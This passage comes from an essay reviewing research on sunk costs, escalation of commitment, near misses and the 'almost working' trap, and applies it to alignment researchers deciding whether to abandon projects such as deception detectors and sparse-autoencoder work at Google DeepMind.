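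Individual studies in their review had mixed results. MBA students and accountants made better decisions than psychology students about whether to continue a property project, while bank employees trained in economics still showed the sunk-cost effect when choosing between holidays. Perhaps training helps most when a problem looks like one from the course. The pooled result can't test this, because only three of the samples were made up of people who knew about economic decisions and were no longer students. It doesn't justify treating knowledge of the fallacy as a safeguard, but it also doesn't show that such knowledge is useless to experienced professionals.

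### Time

Researchers mostly invest time in their projects. Dilip Soman argued in 2001 that people track time less carefully than money because they can't store or replace it, find it harder to add up, and rarely practise accounting for it. In his experiments, sunk time influenced people's choices much less than sunk money did. If this applies to researchers, having spent a year on a project would put less pressure on them to continue than lost money puts on an investor.

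Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated three of Soman's studies with 821 American adults. They registered their methods and analyses before collecting data. In the first study, participants chose between theatre and concert tickets that had cost them different amounts of time or money. In the second, participants chose between projects, and the experimenters varied whether participants had already put time or money into one of them. The table gives the size of each effect as φ, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

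| Comparison | Soman's original | Petrov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets: difference between sunk money and sunk time | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Projects: effect of sunk money | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Projects: effect of sunk time | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The ticket study replicated with a smaller effect, but the project study did not replicate. Soman had found that sunk time had almost no effect on the choice of project, whereas Petrov and colleagues found an effect at least as large as that of money. The project scenario is the more relevant of the two for researchers, and the newer sample was about four times as large as Soman's.

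Soman also reported that people became more susceptible to sunk time after a class on opportunity cost, presumably because they began to treat hours like dollars. If this holds, teaching researchers to put a monetary value on their time could make them more likely to continue a project because of the hours already spent. Petrov and colleagues found no such effect, but their participants read a short passage instead of attending a class, so they may have learned less.

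Chambers (2023) published the replication's reviews in *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker for time…*. Soman, one of the reviewers, thought the results suggested that people's treatment of time is more malleable than their treatment of most other resources. Another reviewer, Christopher Olivola, worried that experienced online participants, unlike Soman's students, might have seen sunk-cost scenarios before. Petrov and colleagues excluded people who said they recognised the materials, but participants could have seen similar ones.

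None of this separates time spent from progress made. *Effects of Sunk Time and Project Completion on Decisions to Continue* (Dredge, Delgado and colleagues, 2018) varied both and found no significant effect of either, although decisions were more closely related to nearness to completion than to sunk time. A conference poster with null results is weak evidence, but the pattern is in the same direction as in the experiments with money.

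Roth and colleagues found that a long delay strengthens the sunk-cost effect in progress decisions. They suggest that the elapsed time may itself count as an investment. It could also make the project seem further along, as spending apparently does when people have nothing better to judge by.

### Mental effort

Researchers also put mental effort into a project. Cunha and Caldieraro (2009) reported the first apparent evidence that sunk mental effort affects choices. They asked people to choose a hypothetical product, then told them about a slightly better one. Those who had worked harder on the original choice were more likely to stay with it. Ross Otto tried to replicate this three times and failed. Billings and Thorsteinson also found that earlier time and effort had no effect on whether people kept their first choice (*Task Enjoyment Does Not Moderate Sunk Cost Effects of Time and Effort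 on Persistence*, 2021).

Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, got a clearer result with real work and real money. Participants counted letters in blocks of Latin words to earn a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered to exchange it for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. Of the 268 people who earned the worse ticket, 23% kept it, compared with 7% of the 197 people who received it without working. Owning the ticket therefore accounts for about a third of the effect, and working for it may account for the rest.

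The people who kept the worse ticket tended to score lower on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. Performance on abstract pattern puzzles, a common measure of reasoning ability, did not predict the choice. Stopping to check a first reaction seems to have helped. Three quarters of those who had worked for their ticket avoided the mistake, but it was unusually easy to see because one ticket was twice as good as the other, and researchers can seldom compare projects that directly.

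All these were utilization decisions, or close to them. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, in *Throwing good effort after bad* (2026), studied effort in progress decisions, with 36 participants in a laboratory and then 89 online. The team included Otto, who had failed to replicate the earlier finding. Participants saw a series of virtual projects, each with a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success, and could invest in each one by solving a short arithmetic problem. Some projects ended after one problem. Others needed a second, which participants could solve or abandon the project. They expected to receive $1 for each success among five projects picked at random. They knew that the chance of success didn't depend on whether their answers were right.

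Participants were much more willing to solve a problem for a project they had already worked on. The regression estimates imply that, with a 50% chance of success, a typical laboratory participant chose to invest in a new project about 75% of the time and in a project they had already worked on for one problem about 93% of the time. For online participants, the figures were about 62% and 93%.

These large differences have a serious weakness as evidence for a sunk-effort effect. Two thirds of the projects required solving a second problem. Participants knew that a project might, but they found out whether it did only after agreeing to solve the first. An existing project had exactly one problem left, while a new one might have two. Because the existing project was closer to completion and likely to take less work to finish, even someone who cared nothing about past effort had a reason to prefer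 it.

Participants also made the second decision only for projects they had accepted at the first. Leaving out the projects they had turned down, perhaps when they were tired or bored, would raise the rate of continuing even if past effort had no influence. The analysis accounted for some people being more willing to invest in general, but not for changes in a person's willingness from one project to the next.

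Bogdanov and colleagues recognise that their main comparison mixes effort with time. They therefore also compared projects whose first problem had been hard with projects whose first problem had been easier. All had one problem left, so the amount of remaining work was the same. Overall, the difficulty of the first problem made no difference to whether people continued. It mattered only when the second problem was hard. The estimates imply that people in the laboratory then continued about 89% of the time after an easier first problem and 93% after a hard one. Online, the figures were about 86% and 93%.

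The pattern appeared in both experiments, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but it might reflect differences between people. People who dislike hard arithmetic will tend to refuse projects that begin with it, so they will make few of the decisions that follow a hard first problem. They will accept projects that begin with an easier problem, then refuse when the next one is hard. Hard work would then seem to encourage more hard work even if past effort affected no one's choices. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another possibility, that solving one hard problem made people more confident about the next.

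The experiments improve on the earlier failures because they test the effect of effort in a setting more like a research project. They provide good evidence that people tend to continue what they have begun, but much weaker evidence that past effort is the reason. The problems also took only seconds to solve, so it is hard to know how a year's work would affect the decision to continue.

### Losses and waste

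If past spending does influence people directly, there are at least two possible explanations. Arkes and Blumer base theirs on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people judge gains and losses. According to the theory, each further loss of the same size hurts less than the one before. Suppose the distress of losing time grows with the square root of the months lost. Losing four months then causes a distress of 2, but for someone who has already lost twelve, losing four more raises the distress only from about 3.5 to 4. Because the additional loss hurts about a quarter as much, a long shot that might recover the whole year looks more attractive than it did at the start. Stopping also makes the loss certain, and people find certain losses especially hard to accept.

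This reasoning only works while the researcher still counts the twelve months as a loss that success could undo. Someone who has written the year off measures new losses from zero, so losing the next four months hurts as much as losing the first four did.

Arkes and Blumer thought a further explanation was needed for why the loss is so hard to accept, and proposed waste aversion. Stopping means admitting that the money was wasted, and continuing puts off that admission. Waste aversion is similar to self-justification, but people may dislike waste even when they had no part in the original decision.

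Arkes tested waste aversion in three studies published in 1996, and Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated them with 659 participants in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*. Two of the three replicated, both with smaller effects. In a scenario about a package of cinema tickets, waste affected how people evaluated a decision, but the effect fell from 0.43 to 0.26 on a scale where 0.2 is small. In a scenario about a project to make tents, waste affected what people would do, but the effect fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on a different scale, where 0.1 is small. The third scenario, about a tax program, showed no effect. A check suggested that this version had not given participants the intended impression of waste, so it was a poor test of the theory.

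Zhu and Feldman also asked participants for their reasons, and in the tent scenario people rated minimising waste as the most important. People therefore seem to dislike waste and to be aware that they do, but on this evidence the dislike changes few decisions. It may be stronger when people have spent a year on their own work, whereas participants in the tent scenario had not made the tent.

### A year into a project that seems nearly done

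The previous section's example of a team building a detector for deceptive answers illustrates what these findings predict. After a year, the team has collected and labelled its examples and trained the detector. Only the final test remains, which costs 10 and has a 70% chance of success. A finished detector is worth 100, so continuing has an expected value of 60 (70% of 100, minus 10).

Now suppose another group publishes a simpler detector that catches more deceptive answers. The team's version would still be of some use as a comparison, so its value drops to 10. Continuing is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 10 = −3, and the team should stop. It is in the same position as the aircraft company, and the experiments suggest many teams would run the last test anyway.

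The completion experiments also suggest that the one remaining stage would influence the team more than the year it has already spent. A second team might also have worked for a year but just found that its examples are unusable, so that it has to start again. If sunk time were the main influence, both teams would be equally reluctant to stop, but based on the completion experiments, the second team should find it much easier. The risk of escalation should therefore be greatest late in a project that appears to have gone well.

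Participants in an experiment can be told that a project is 90% complete, but researchers have to judge how close their own project is to completion, and partial results can mislead them. Without a clear measure of progress, they may take a year already spent as a sign that the end is near, as participants seem to have done with money. The time spent could then affect their decision whether to continue by making the remaining work look shorter than it is.

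Nearness to completion also limits what a researcher can learn by imagining a colleague who takes over the project today. The comparison is meant to remove the influence of the researcher's own past effort. It may not fully do so, since *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* refers to recent studies suggesting that people may also escalate because of what others have invested. The larger problem is that the colleague, too, has only one stage left to finish. The bank managers in Garland and Conlon's study wanted to finish the nearly complete projects they read about, even though they had never worked on them.

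## Personal responsibility and identity

The bank managers in the previous section wanted to finish projects that other people had started. Most researchers chose their own project, argued for it, and may be known for it. Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), which began the study of escalation, tested whether people invest more in a failing course of action when they chose it themselves.

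### Staw's two-stage investment task

Staw asked 240 business students to play a senior financial officer at a company with falling profits. The company had $10 million to spend on research in either its consumer products or industrial products division. Students read about both divisions, picked one, and wrote a brief justification. The story then moved forward five years, and the students saw new financial results for both divisions and had another $20 million to split between them in any proportion.

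In Staw's experiment, half the students made the first investment decision themselves, and the other half read that a previous officer had made it. Within each half, some read that the chosen division had since done well and the other badly, and the rest read the reverse. The table shows how much of the $20 million students gave, on average, to the chosen division.

| Who made the first decision | Division then did well | Division then did badly |
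|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| A previous officer | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

Students who had chosen a failing division gave it about two thirds of the money. Every other group gave the division less than half.

Nobody can say what the right amount of funding was, because a division that is losing money might be the one that most needs research. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) explains that experimenters therefore treat people who did not make the first decision as a more or less impartial standard. In Staw's experiment, students who had made the first decision allocated $3.6 million more than students who had inherited it when the decision had failed, but only $0.8 million more when it had succeeded.

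Staw explained this by self-justification, an idea based on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their view of themselves. Students who think of themselves as competent but whose decision has lost money can either admit the mistake or try to show that it wasn't one. Investing more lets them keep trying, since the division might still recover. Students who inherited the decision had no choice of their own to defend, and those whose division had done well didn't need to defend theirs. The theory therefore predicts unusually high investment in only one of the four groups, the students who had made a decision that lost money, and Staw found this.

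### What happened when others repeated it

In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave online participants a Polish translation of Staw's scenario. After excluding people who had finished implausibly fast or taken very long, they had 365 participants, about 50% more than the original study. Participants who had made the first decision themselves allocated about as much to the chosen division as those who had not, whether the division had done well or badly. Both groups tended to give more to a division that had done well.

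Białek and colleagues describe this last result as consistent with Staw's, but his averages show the opposite, since his students gave more to the chosen division when it had done badly. The Polish participants mostly put money where the results looked better, so they did not show a weaker version of the original pattern.

Indifference is unlikely to explain the lack of overall escalation. Participants who didn't care might have split the money equally, but only 40 people did, and excluding them hardly changed the results. The study also tested whether people who are good with numbers, or who stop to check their first reaction, escalate less. Neither ability made a difference, but because there was no overall escalation, this is weak evidence about who is vulnerable to it.

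Unlike Staw, Białek and colleagues did not ask participants to justify their first decision in writing, because written justification is not part of Staw's hypothesis and writing could improve people's memory of what they had read. This gives a cleaner test of responsibility, but it may also have removed some of what made Staw's students feel committed, since someone who has only picked an option has given no reasons that later events could contradict. The survey also had no attention or comprehension checks, and its participants came from social media, word of mouth and a paid pool instead of a business school.

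People who have to justify a decision in writing do not reliably invest more in it after it fails than people who inherited it. If they did, the effect would be especially relevant to researchers, who defend their choices in proposals and papers. In an experiment by Schultze and colleagues at the University of Göttingen, students who had made the first decision and given written reasons for it allocated €3.74 million of a possible €8 million to their division after it failed, while students who had inherited the decision allocated €3.60 million. The students had first been asked to choose extra information about the case, which might have made them more careful, although they never read it.

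A later experiment in the same laboratory did find a substantial effect (about d = 0.64). After failure, students who had made the first decision gave the division €11.48 million out of €20 million, while those who had not gave €8.66 million. An effect this large would probably have shown up among the 365 people in the Polish sample, so sample size is not a good explanation for the null result.

The most recent test, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2025), reports partial support for Staw's findings on personal responsibility from preregistered replications. With this partial replication, the evidence for the effect is better than the Polish study alone would suggest.

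Results have been mixed for decades. Singer and Singer (1986) gave people the same role as Staw's most committed group, who had chosen a division that then failed, and saw no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funding, and others divided the money about equally. But the experiment had no group that had inherited the decision, so it could not measure the effect of responsibility. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation but that it can occur without them. Białek and colleagues also cite a study that found the effect in simulated managerial decisions, one that did not find it in marketing, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones.

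Economists have tried the task under their own standard procedures. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had been responsible for the original investment. This suggests that bad news alone may not be enough to produce the reaction. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, studied a working organisation and found conditional support for the idea that escalation decreases when someone other than the original decision-maker decides whether to continue.

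FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only two attempts to replicate *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, one with mixed results and one that failed. The wider evidence is somewhat more favorable. It supports moderate confidence that making a choice can increase later investment in it, but little confidence that the effect is reliable or as strong as Staw found. It is also unclear whether self-justification causes the effect.

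### Choosing a project or preferring it

People who choose an option usually like it better than the alternative, while some people who inherit the choice would have chosen differently. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) argue in *Preference-based escalation* that this difference explains why people responsible for the original choice invest more.

Suppose every student gives a failing division $12 million if they preferred it from the start and $8 million if they preferred the other one. Students who chose the division all preferred it, so they give $12 million on average. If half of those who inherited it would have preferred the other, their average is $10 million. Initial preferences alone produce this $2 million gap, so it would look like an effect of responsibility even if no student was trying to justify an earlier choice.

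In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people who had made a choice themselves favoured it more strongly than people who had not, and that those who favoured it invested more and persisted longer. Responsibility had no further effect once the researchers controlled for preference. People who had not made the choice but agreed with it invested about as much as those who had made it.

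Preference for the chosen division doesn't obviously explain Staw's results on its own, because students who had chosen a division should then also have given it noticeably more after success than students who hadn't. They gave it only $0.8 million more. Good results may have won over students who would have chosen the other division, which would have narrowed the gap.

Preference and self-justification are also hard to separate. If choosing an option makes people like it more, self-justification could make them persist by increasing their preference, and an analysis that controls for preference would hide that effect. People who agreed with a choice they had not made are better evidence for the preference account, because they persisted with no decision of their own to defend.

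The two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when a struggling project gets a new leader. If the problem is self-justification, someone who had no part in starting the project should find it easier to stop. If the problem is preference, a new leader who took the job because they believe in the method may persist just as long as the founder would have. A group that works on one approach to alignment tends to attract people who like that approach, so even new members may not judge it impartially.

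Persisting because of a preference can be right if the preference is based on good evidence. Such evidence justifies more initial confidence, and the earlier example of a workable or hopeless method showed that someone who starts out more confident can be right to continue for longer. The students in Staw's experiment had much less evidence to justify a preference, since profits were falling in both divisions. But even a researcher with good initial reasons risks letting the preference affect how they interpret later results.

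### How attachment changes the reading of evidence

Psychologists no longer think that people responsible for a failure seek out reassuring information. The main evidence that they do was a 1987 experiment by Conlon and Parks, in which such people preferred information about a project's past to information about its future. Conlon and Parks thought the participants were looking for ways to defend their decision. But each group had only twelve people, and the most popular item was a report on why past research projects had succeeded or failed, which anyone trying to make a good decision would want to read.

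Schultze and colleagues repeated the experiment with 176 students in the comparable groups and did not find the preference. They also let students choose between experts who supported the original decision and experts who criticised it. Of the students responsible for a failure, 39% chose a supporter, compared with 46% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In two further experiments, students who could choose several reports again chose a balanced mix.

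The bias appeared when the students judged the expert reports they had read. In the third experiment, 164 students learned that a division had done badly after its first investment. They chose to read four of eight expert reports, half of which recommended further investment and half opposed it. They then rated each report's credibility and relevance and its author's expertise. Schultze and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 20 people who had no investment decision to make.

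Students who had inherited the first decision rated the reports much as the neutral readers had, while those who had made it themselves rated them about 0.4 points more favourable to continuing on an 11-point scale. The shift was small but accounted for roughly a third of the association between responsibility and further investment. The students might have first decided to invest and then rated the reports to match, so a fourth experiment varied the quality of the arguments in the reports. The bias reappeared and again explained part of the additional investment.

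People may pay more attention to information that conflicts with their views and therefore find more faults in it, sometimes without realising it. A researcher might spend two days looking for a bug after a negative result but put a positive one straight into a slide deck. Looking for the bug is sensible, because a mistake in the code can hide a real effect. But a mistake can also create a false effect, so checking only the negative results will make the method look better than it is.

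Small errors of this kind accumulate. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a method works, and each failed experiment should halve those odds. After four failures, the odds are 1 to 16, or a chance of about 6%. If the researcher instead finds some fault with each experiment and reduces the odds by only a fifth each time, they put the chance at 29% after the same four failures. If success is worth 100 and the best alternative is worth 24, as in the first section's example, the researcher will continue when they should stop. This can happen even if they asked their harshest critics for comments and ran every experiment the critics suggested.

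### When failure reflects on the person

The students in these experiments had no history with the divisions they chose. A failure can matter more when it concerns something people value about themselves. In a 1986 paper, Joel Brockner and colleagues argued that people are more likely to escalate their commitment after feedback with negative implications for their self-identity, or sense of who they are.

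*Vicarious Entrapment* describes escalation of commitment in terms of dissonance. Failure conflicts with people's positive view of themselves, and they try to resolve the conflict by investing more in the hope of proving they were right. Psychologists have therefore tried to reduce escalation through self-affirmation, in which people reflect on other things they value about themselves.

This account goes further than Staw's because it predicts that two people who are equally responsible for a failure will react differently if the failure threatens only one of them. If a detector for deceptive answers turns out to be no better than asking the model whether it is lying, an engineer who picked it from several available tools learns that the tool is not very good. For the researcher who invented it, the same result also casts doubt on their past papers and on the expertise that colleagues consult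 them for, so they may take criticism of the detector as criticism of their judgement.

If a method doesn't work, the researcher's knowledge of it will be less useful, and their earlier papers may matter less. These losses come from the method's failure, so another six months of work won't prevent them.

Failure can also threaten the moral self-regard that Schaumberg and Wiltermuth studied. A researcher who is comfortable being wrong could still find it painful to conclude that two years of work has not made anyone safer.

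It is difficult to establish how much threats to self-image matter compared with other causes of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled results from more than 160 studies to compare the determinants of escalation and the theories behind them. It found strong evidence that money and time already spent are associated with escalation. Researchers have also studied threats to the ego as a determinant.

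Comparing the average effects of responsibility and sunk cost is risky because many experiments change several things at once. The average for responsibility may include some effect of preference, and the average for sunk cost may include some effect of completion.

The difference of d = 0.64 between responsible and other students in Göttingen is larger than the average of 0.44 that Roth and colleagues found for sunk costs in progress decisions. But the Göttingen figure comes from one experiment, while the sunk-cost average comes from 62 samples, and the Polish study found practically no effect of responsibility. These results therefore don't show that responsibility is the stronger influence.

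### Researchers who are known for a method

Few studies have directly measured escalation in scientists. None of the experiments in this section followed researchers as they decided whether to continue their own projects. The closest evidence concerns how scientists judge other people's work.

Jonathan Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, showed research reports to graduate students in the sciences and to practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated reports higher when they agreed with what they already believed. Among the graduate students, the difference was larger for those with stronger beliefs. It was also larger for general judgements, such as the quality of a study's methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the study had randomised its subjects properly.

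Koehler pointed out that marking a study down because it contradicts one's beliefs may be defensible. If there are good reasons to believe something, a study that contradicts it is more likely to contain a mistake than one that agrees. Someone who had measured a dozen times that a detector works would be right to suspect a thirteenth measurement of zero. But treating the study's low mark as a further reason to keep the belief is an error, because it counts the same belief twice.

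Koehler's results suggest asking specific questions about unwelcome evidence. A researcher's attachment to a project can more easily affect the answer to "Is this a good experiment?" than the answer to "Did the test set include examples from the training data?" However, Koehler studied judgements of evidence and did not test whether more specific questions lead anyone to drop a project.

Company founders face a similar problem, because investors and customers often ask them to change an idea that they regard as part of themselves. Matthew Grimes (2018), in *The Pivot*, describes how founders respond by reworking their identity as well as the idea. A researcher known for sparse autoencoders might likewise have to see themselves as someone who studies how models reason and uses sparse autoencoders when they help. The comparison has limits, since a founder can learn within weeks that nobody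 wants the product, whereas an alignment researcher may wait years for an equally clear answer.

*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) is a first-person account of this kind of change. Tan had become convinced that sparse feature circuits, which map how the features found by sparse autoencoders combine to produce a model's behaviour, would make it possible to understand language models completely. Tan built a tool for displaying these circuits, worked on extending the method during a research training programme, and searched a small Google model for the circuits that make it refuse requests, but found little of interest. After six months, Tan decided to leave mechanistic interpretability for work that relies more on observing how models behave.

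The essay begins with the question Tan cares about, which is how powerful AI systems think, including their goals and beliefs. Tan judged mechanistic interpretability by its progress on that question and was disappointed. Tan also thinks the field often concentrates too much on proving that a favoured method is valid. Someone who identifies with a question can change methods and still see themselves as doing the same work, which may make a method easier to leave.

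Tan attributes the lack of progress partly to the method, arguing that existing sparse autoencoders may not be good enough to reveal much about circuits. Tan also cites a shortage of good mentoring, poor self-management and "mediocre research taste", and names motivation as the biggest problem. Six months of weak results are evidence about all of these. A researcher who blames only themselves may keep working on a bad method to prove they are capable. Blaming only the method may lead a researcher to abandon a good one before learning to use it.

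Tan was probably less attached than many researchers would be. Six months is a short time, and Tan most enjoyed criticising interpretability research, which was roughly the subject of Tan's first paper at a major machine-learning conference. Tan's reputation as a critic did not depend on sparse autoencoders succeeding. Tan also had another research position waiting. Still, the decision was uncomfortable, because others were becoming more optimistic about interpretability just as Tan was losing confidence in it.

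Tan's essay and the DeepMind interpretability team's account of its disappointment with sparse autoencoders both come from people who managed to change their minds. Researchers too attached to a method to question it are unlikely to write about leaving it, so published accounts probably make changing one's mind look easier than it usually is.

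## Partial success and the "almost working" trap

Tan spent six months on feature circuits and found little of interest, which probably made the method easier to leave. A method that partly works is harder to drop. A detector for deceptive answers might catch most lies in one test, miss them in the next, and recover after a small fix. Researchers fall into the "almost working" trap when they persist because each partial success makes it seem that one more fix will make the method work. The trap is hard to recognise because good methods also produce partial successes before they work properly.

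### Occasional rewards

Animals that get food only some of the times they press a lever usually keep pressing longer after the food stops than animals that got it every time. In a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment*, Goltz proposed that a similar process leads people to keep investing. The proposal builds on work by the psychologist E. J. Capaldi, who argued that an animal that has often found food after a run of failures learns to treat failure as a sign that food is coming.

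Goltz (1992), in *A Sequential Learning Analysis of Decisions in Organizations to Escalate Investments*, tested the idea in two experiments. Participants made a series of investments, and Goltz varied the pattern of gains and losses before the investments began to lose every time. People whose earlier investments had paid off irregularly put more into the losing ones, as did people with no earlier experience of the task. Donald Hantula and Charles Crowell published a replication in 1994.

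The people with no earlier experience complicate the explanation, because they persisted without any earlier rewards. Perhaps people persist when they can't tell that something has changed. An investor who used to succeed 95% of the time would see three losses in a row only about once in 8,000 tries, so three losses are a clear warning. For an investor who used to succeed 20% of the time, even ten losses in a row have an 11% chance of happening through bad luck, and a newcomer has no past success rate to compare the losses with.

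Michael Bowen's 1987 decision dilemma theory holds that people continue when feedback is too ambiguous to show that they are failing. In one test of the theory, participants first received either clear or ambiguous feedback, and then only negative feedback. Those who had started with ambiguous feedback escalated and the others did not. Participants escalated less if the experimenters had given them a standard for judging the feedback.

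People do become less willing to continue a project that keeps failing, but slowly. In *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018) gave 110 students an extended version of Arkes and Blumer's aircraft problem, in which the project kept needing more money and never succeeded. An estimated 98% continued at the first chance to abandon it, but only 68% at the fourth. Students who continued became angrier and less confident, and those with less confidence were less likely to continue at the next decision. An occasional success might interrupt this decline by restoring confidence, but the experiment did not test that.

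Most experiments in a good research project fail, so researchers are right to tolerate frequent failure. But this tolerance makes them slow to notice when a method has stopped producing anything. If one experiment in five usually works, a researcher has to see 14 failures in a row before the chance of getting such a run through bad luck alone drops below 5%. At one experiment a week, that takes more than three months, and a single lucky result in the meantime restarts the count.

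### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that looks close to a success. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) contrast two kinds of near miss. A basketball player whose free throw hits the rim learns something about how to throw the next one, but a gambler who gets two cherries and a lemon learns nothing, because every spin is random and practice doesn't improve the odds.

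Near misses can make people want to keep gambling. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which 40 volunteers played a slot machine with two reels. The player or the computer chose a picture on the left reel, and the player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped at the same picture. In a third of rounds, it stopped one place away. Players who had chosen the picture themselves found these near misses less pleasant than clear misses, but had a stronger desire to keep playing after them. Near misses did not increase that desire when the computer had chosen. Clark and his colleagues suggest that players take a near miss as evidence that they are getting better at the game, as they reasonably could in a game of skill such as target practice.

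Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), in *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, repeated the test in preregistered online experiments with 148 to 172 people each. Near misses again made people more eager to continue, and also made them start the next spin sooner and bet more on it. Unlike the volunteers in 2009, these players found near misses more pleasant than clear misses, so it is uncertain why near misses motivate people.

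Researchers also disagree about whether near misses make people play longer. Pisklak and his colleagues reviewed the earlier experiments and found inconsistent results. In one often-cited study by Cote and colleagues, people who kept seeing near misses played longer after the wins had stopped. But in the first part of that study, a near miss had come before every win, so players who saw one had a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. They had learned a rule that was true at the time but doesn't hold for real slot machines.

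Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own experiments. They analysed 178 students who had played 300 rounds of a simple gambling game and chosen to continue. From then on nobody could win. Some students saw near misses in place of the wins, and others saw losing patterns that looked less like a win. The two groups did not differ reliably in how long they continued, and two similar experiments with eight pigeons each also found no reliable difference. But the method may be too insensitive to detect an effect. In a further experiment, the pigeons had clearly learned that a signal meant food, but even that signal did not make them persist longer once the food had stopped.

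According to FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, a preregistered study of scratch cards that Stange and Dixon reported in 2020 also found that near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought. There is therefore fairly good evidence that near misses make people want to try again, but much weaker evidence that they keep people trying for longer.

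Researchers choose their own experiments, as Clark's more motivated players chose their own pictures, but researchers really can improve with practice. A near miss in research may therefore be useful evidence, provided near misses are more common with methods that will eventually work. Suppose a researcher gives a method a 27% chance of being workable, as in the earlier example after six failed months. If near misses are three times as common with workable methods as with hopeless ones, a near miss raises the chance to 53%. If they are equally common, the chance stays at 27%, however close the result came.

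A method that cannot succeed may still often produce near misses. A team that wants its detector to catch 95% of deceptive answers may be encouraged when it catches 85%. But if the deceptive answers in the test happen to be longer than the honest ones, a detector that only measures length might also catch 85%, and no adjustment will get it to 95% on answers of equal length.

### Attention narrows to the current goal

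Progress also affects which information people use. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied this with a game in which 30 participants filled fishing nets. In each round, participants saw how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer and chose one to add to the net. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so switching meant emptying it. Each full net earned 25 pence, and the number of rounds was limited. The offers drifted and sometimes jumped, so it was often worth giving up a partly filled net.

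Participants kept their current choice longer than a computer model that approximated the best strategy, and the difference grew as the net filled. They could have reason to switch if the supply of their current seafood collapsed or another kind became plentiful. Both changes influenced them less as the net filled, but the influence of better alternatives faded faster.

Holton and colleagues measured attention separately. Between decisions, pictures of the three creatures flashed for half a second, and participants clicked where each had appeared. They were more accurate for the creature they were collecting, and this accuracy improved the longer they had been collecting it. Participants with a bigger accuracy advantage for the current creature also persisted more in the main game (a correlation of 0.50).

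The correlation doesn't show that narrowed attention causes persistence, since both could result from caring more about finishing. Evidence from 23 patients with brain damage is suggestive. Five of them had damage to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain whose activity had tracked progress in the healthy participants. These five persisted less and filled their nets faster than the other patients. But five patients is a very small sample, and a net took only about seven rounds to fill.

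If the same thing happens over months of research, a team with a promising method will still notice when its own results get worse, but may overlook improvements in a rival method and so underestimate the opportunity cost of continuing. This differs from the completion effect, in which being close to the end makes finishing itself more attractive. It also needs a different remedy, which is to re-examine the alternatives even when nothing has gone wrong with the team's own method.

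### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

The Google DeepMind interpretability team's work on sparse autoencoders is a well-documented case of partial success in alignment research. A language model's internal activity for each piece of text is a long list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rebuilds that list by adding together a few features. In the standard version, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

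where the reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one, and λ sets how strongly the training discourages the use of many features. An autoencoder scores better than another if it has a lower error while using the same number of features.

In 2024 the team improved these two scores by designing new kinds of autoencoder, and it released Gemma Scope, a public collection of them for Google's Gemma models. But as the first section described, the team could not tell whether the method was becoming useful just because the error fell. It also could not check the features against a model's true concepts, because nobody has a list of those concepts. A team in this position can set a new record every few months without learning whether it is any closer to its goal.

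The team then looked for a practical task on which autoencoders should have an advantage. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the results in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. The usual simple tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because a probe uses all the numbers, it might rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a detector based on a few autoencoder features to avoid this and work better on unfamiliar data.

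They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. This score is the probability that the detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best single autoencoder feature did worse. Detectors that combined five or more features came close to the probe but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

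The team suspected that its test had been unfair to the autoencoders because they had not been trained on any real chatbot conversations. Retraining them on conversations helped but did not close the gap, and several variations on the retraining made no clear difference. Partial improvement like this can lead a team to try yet another fix.

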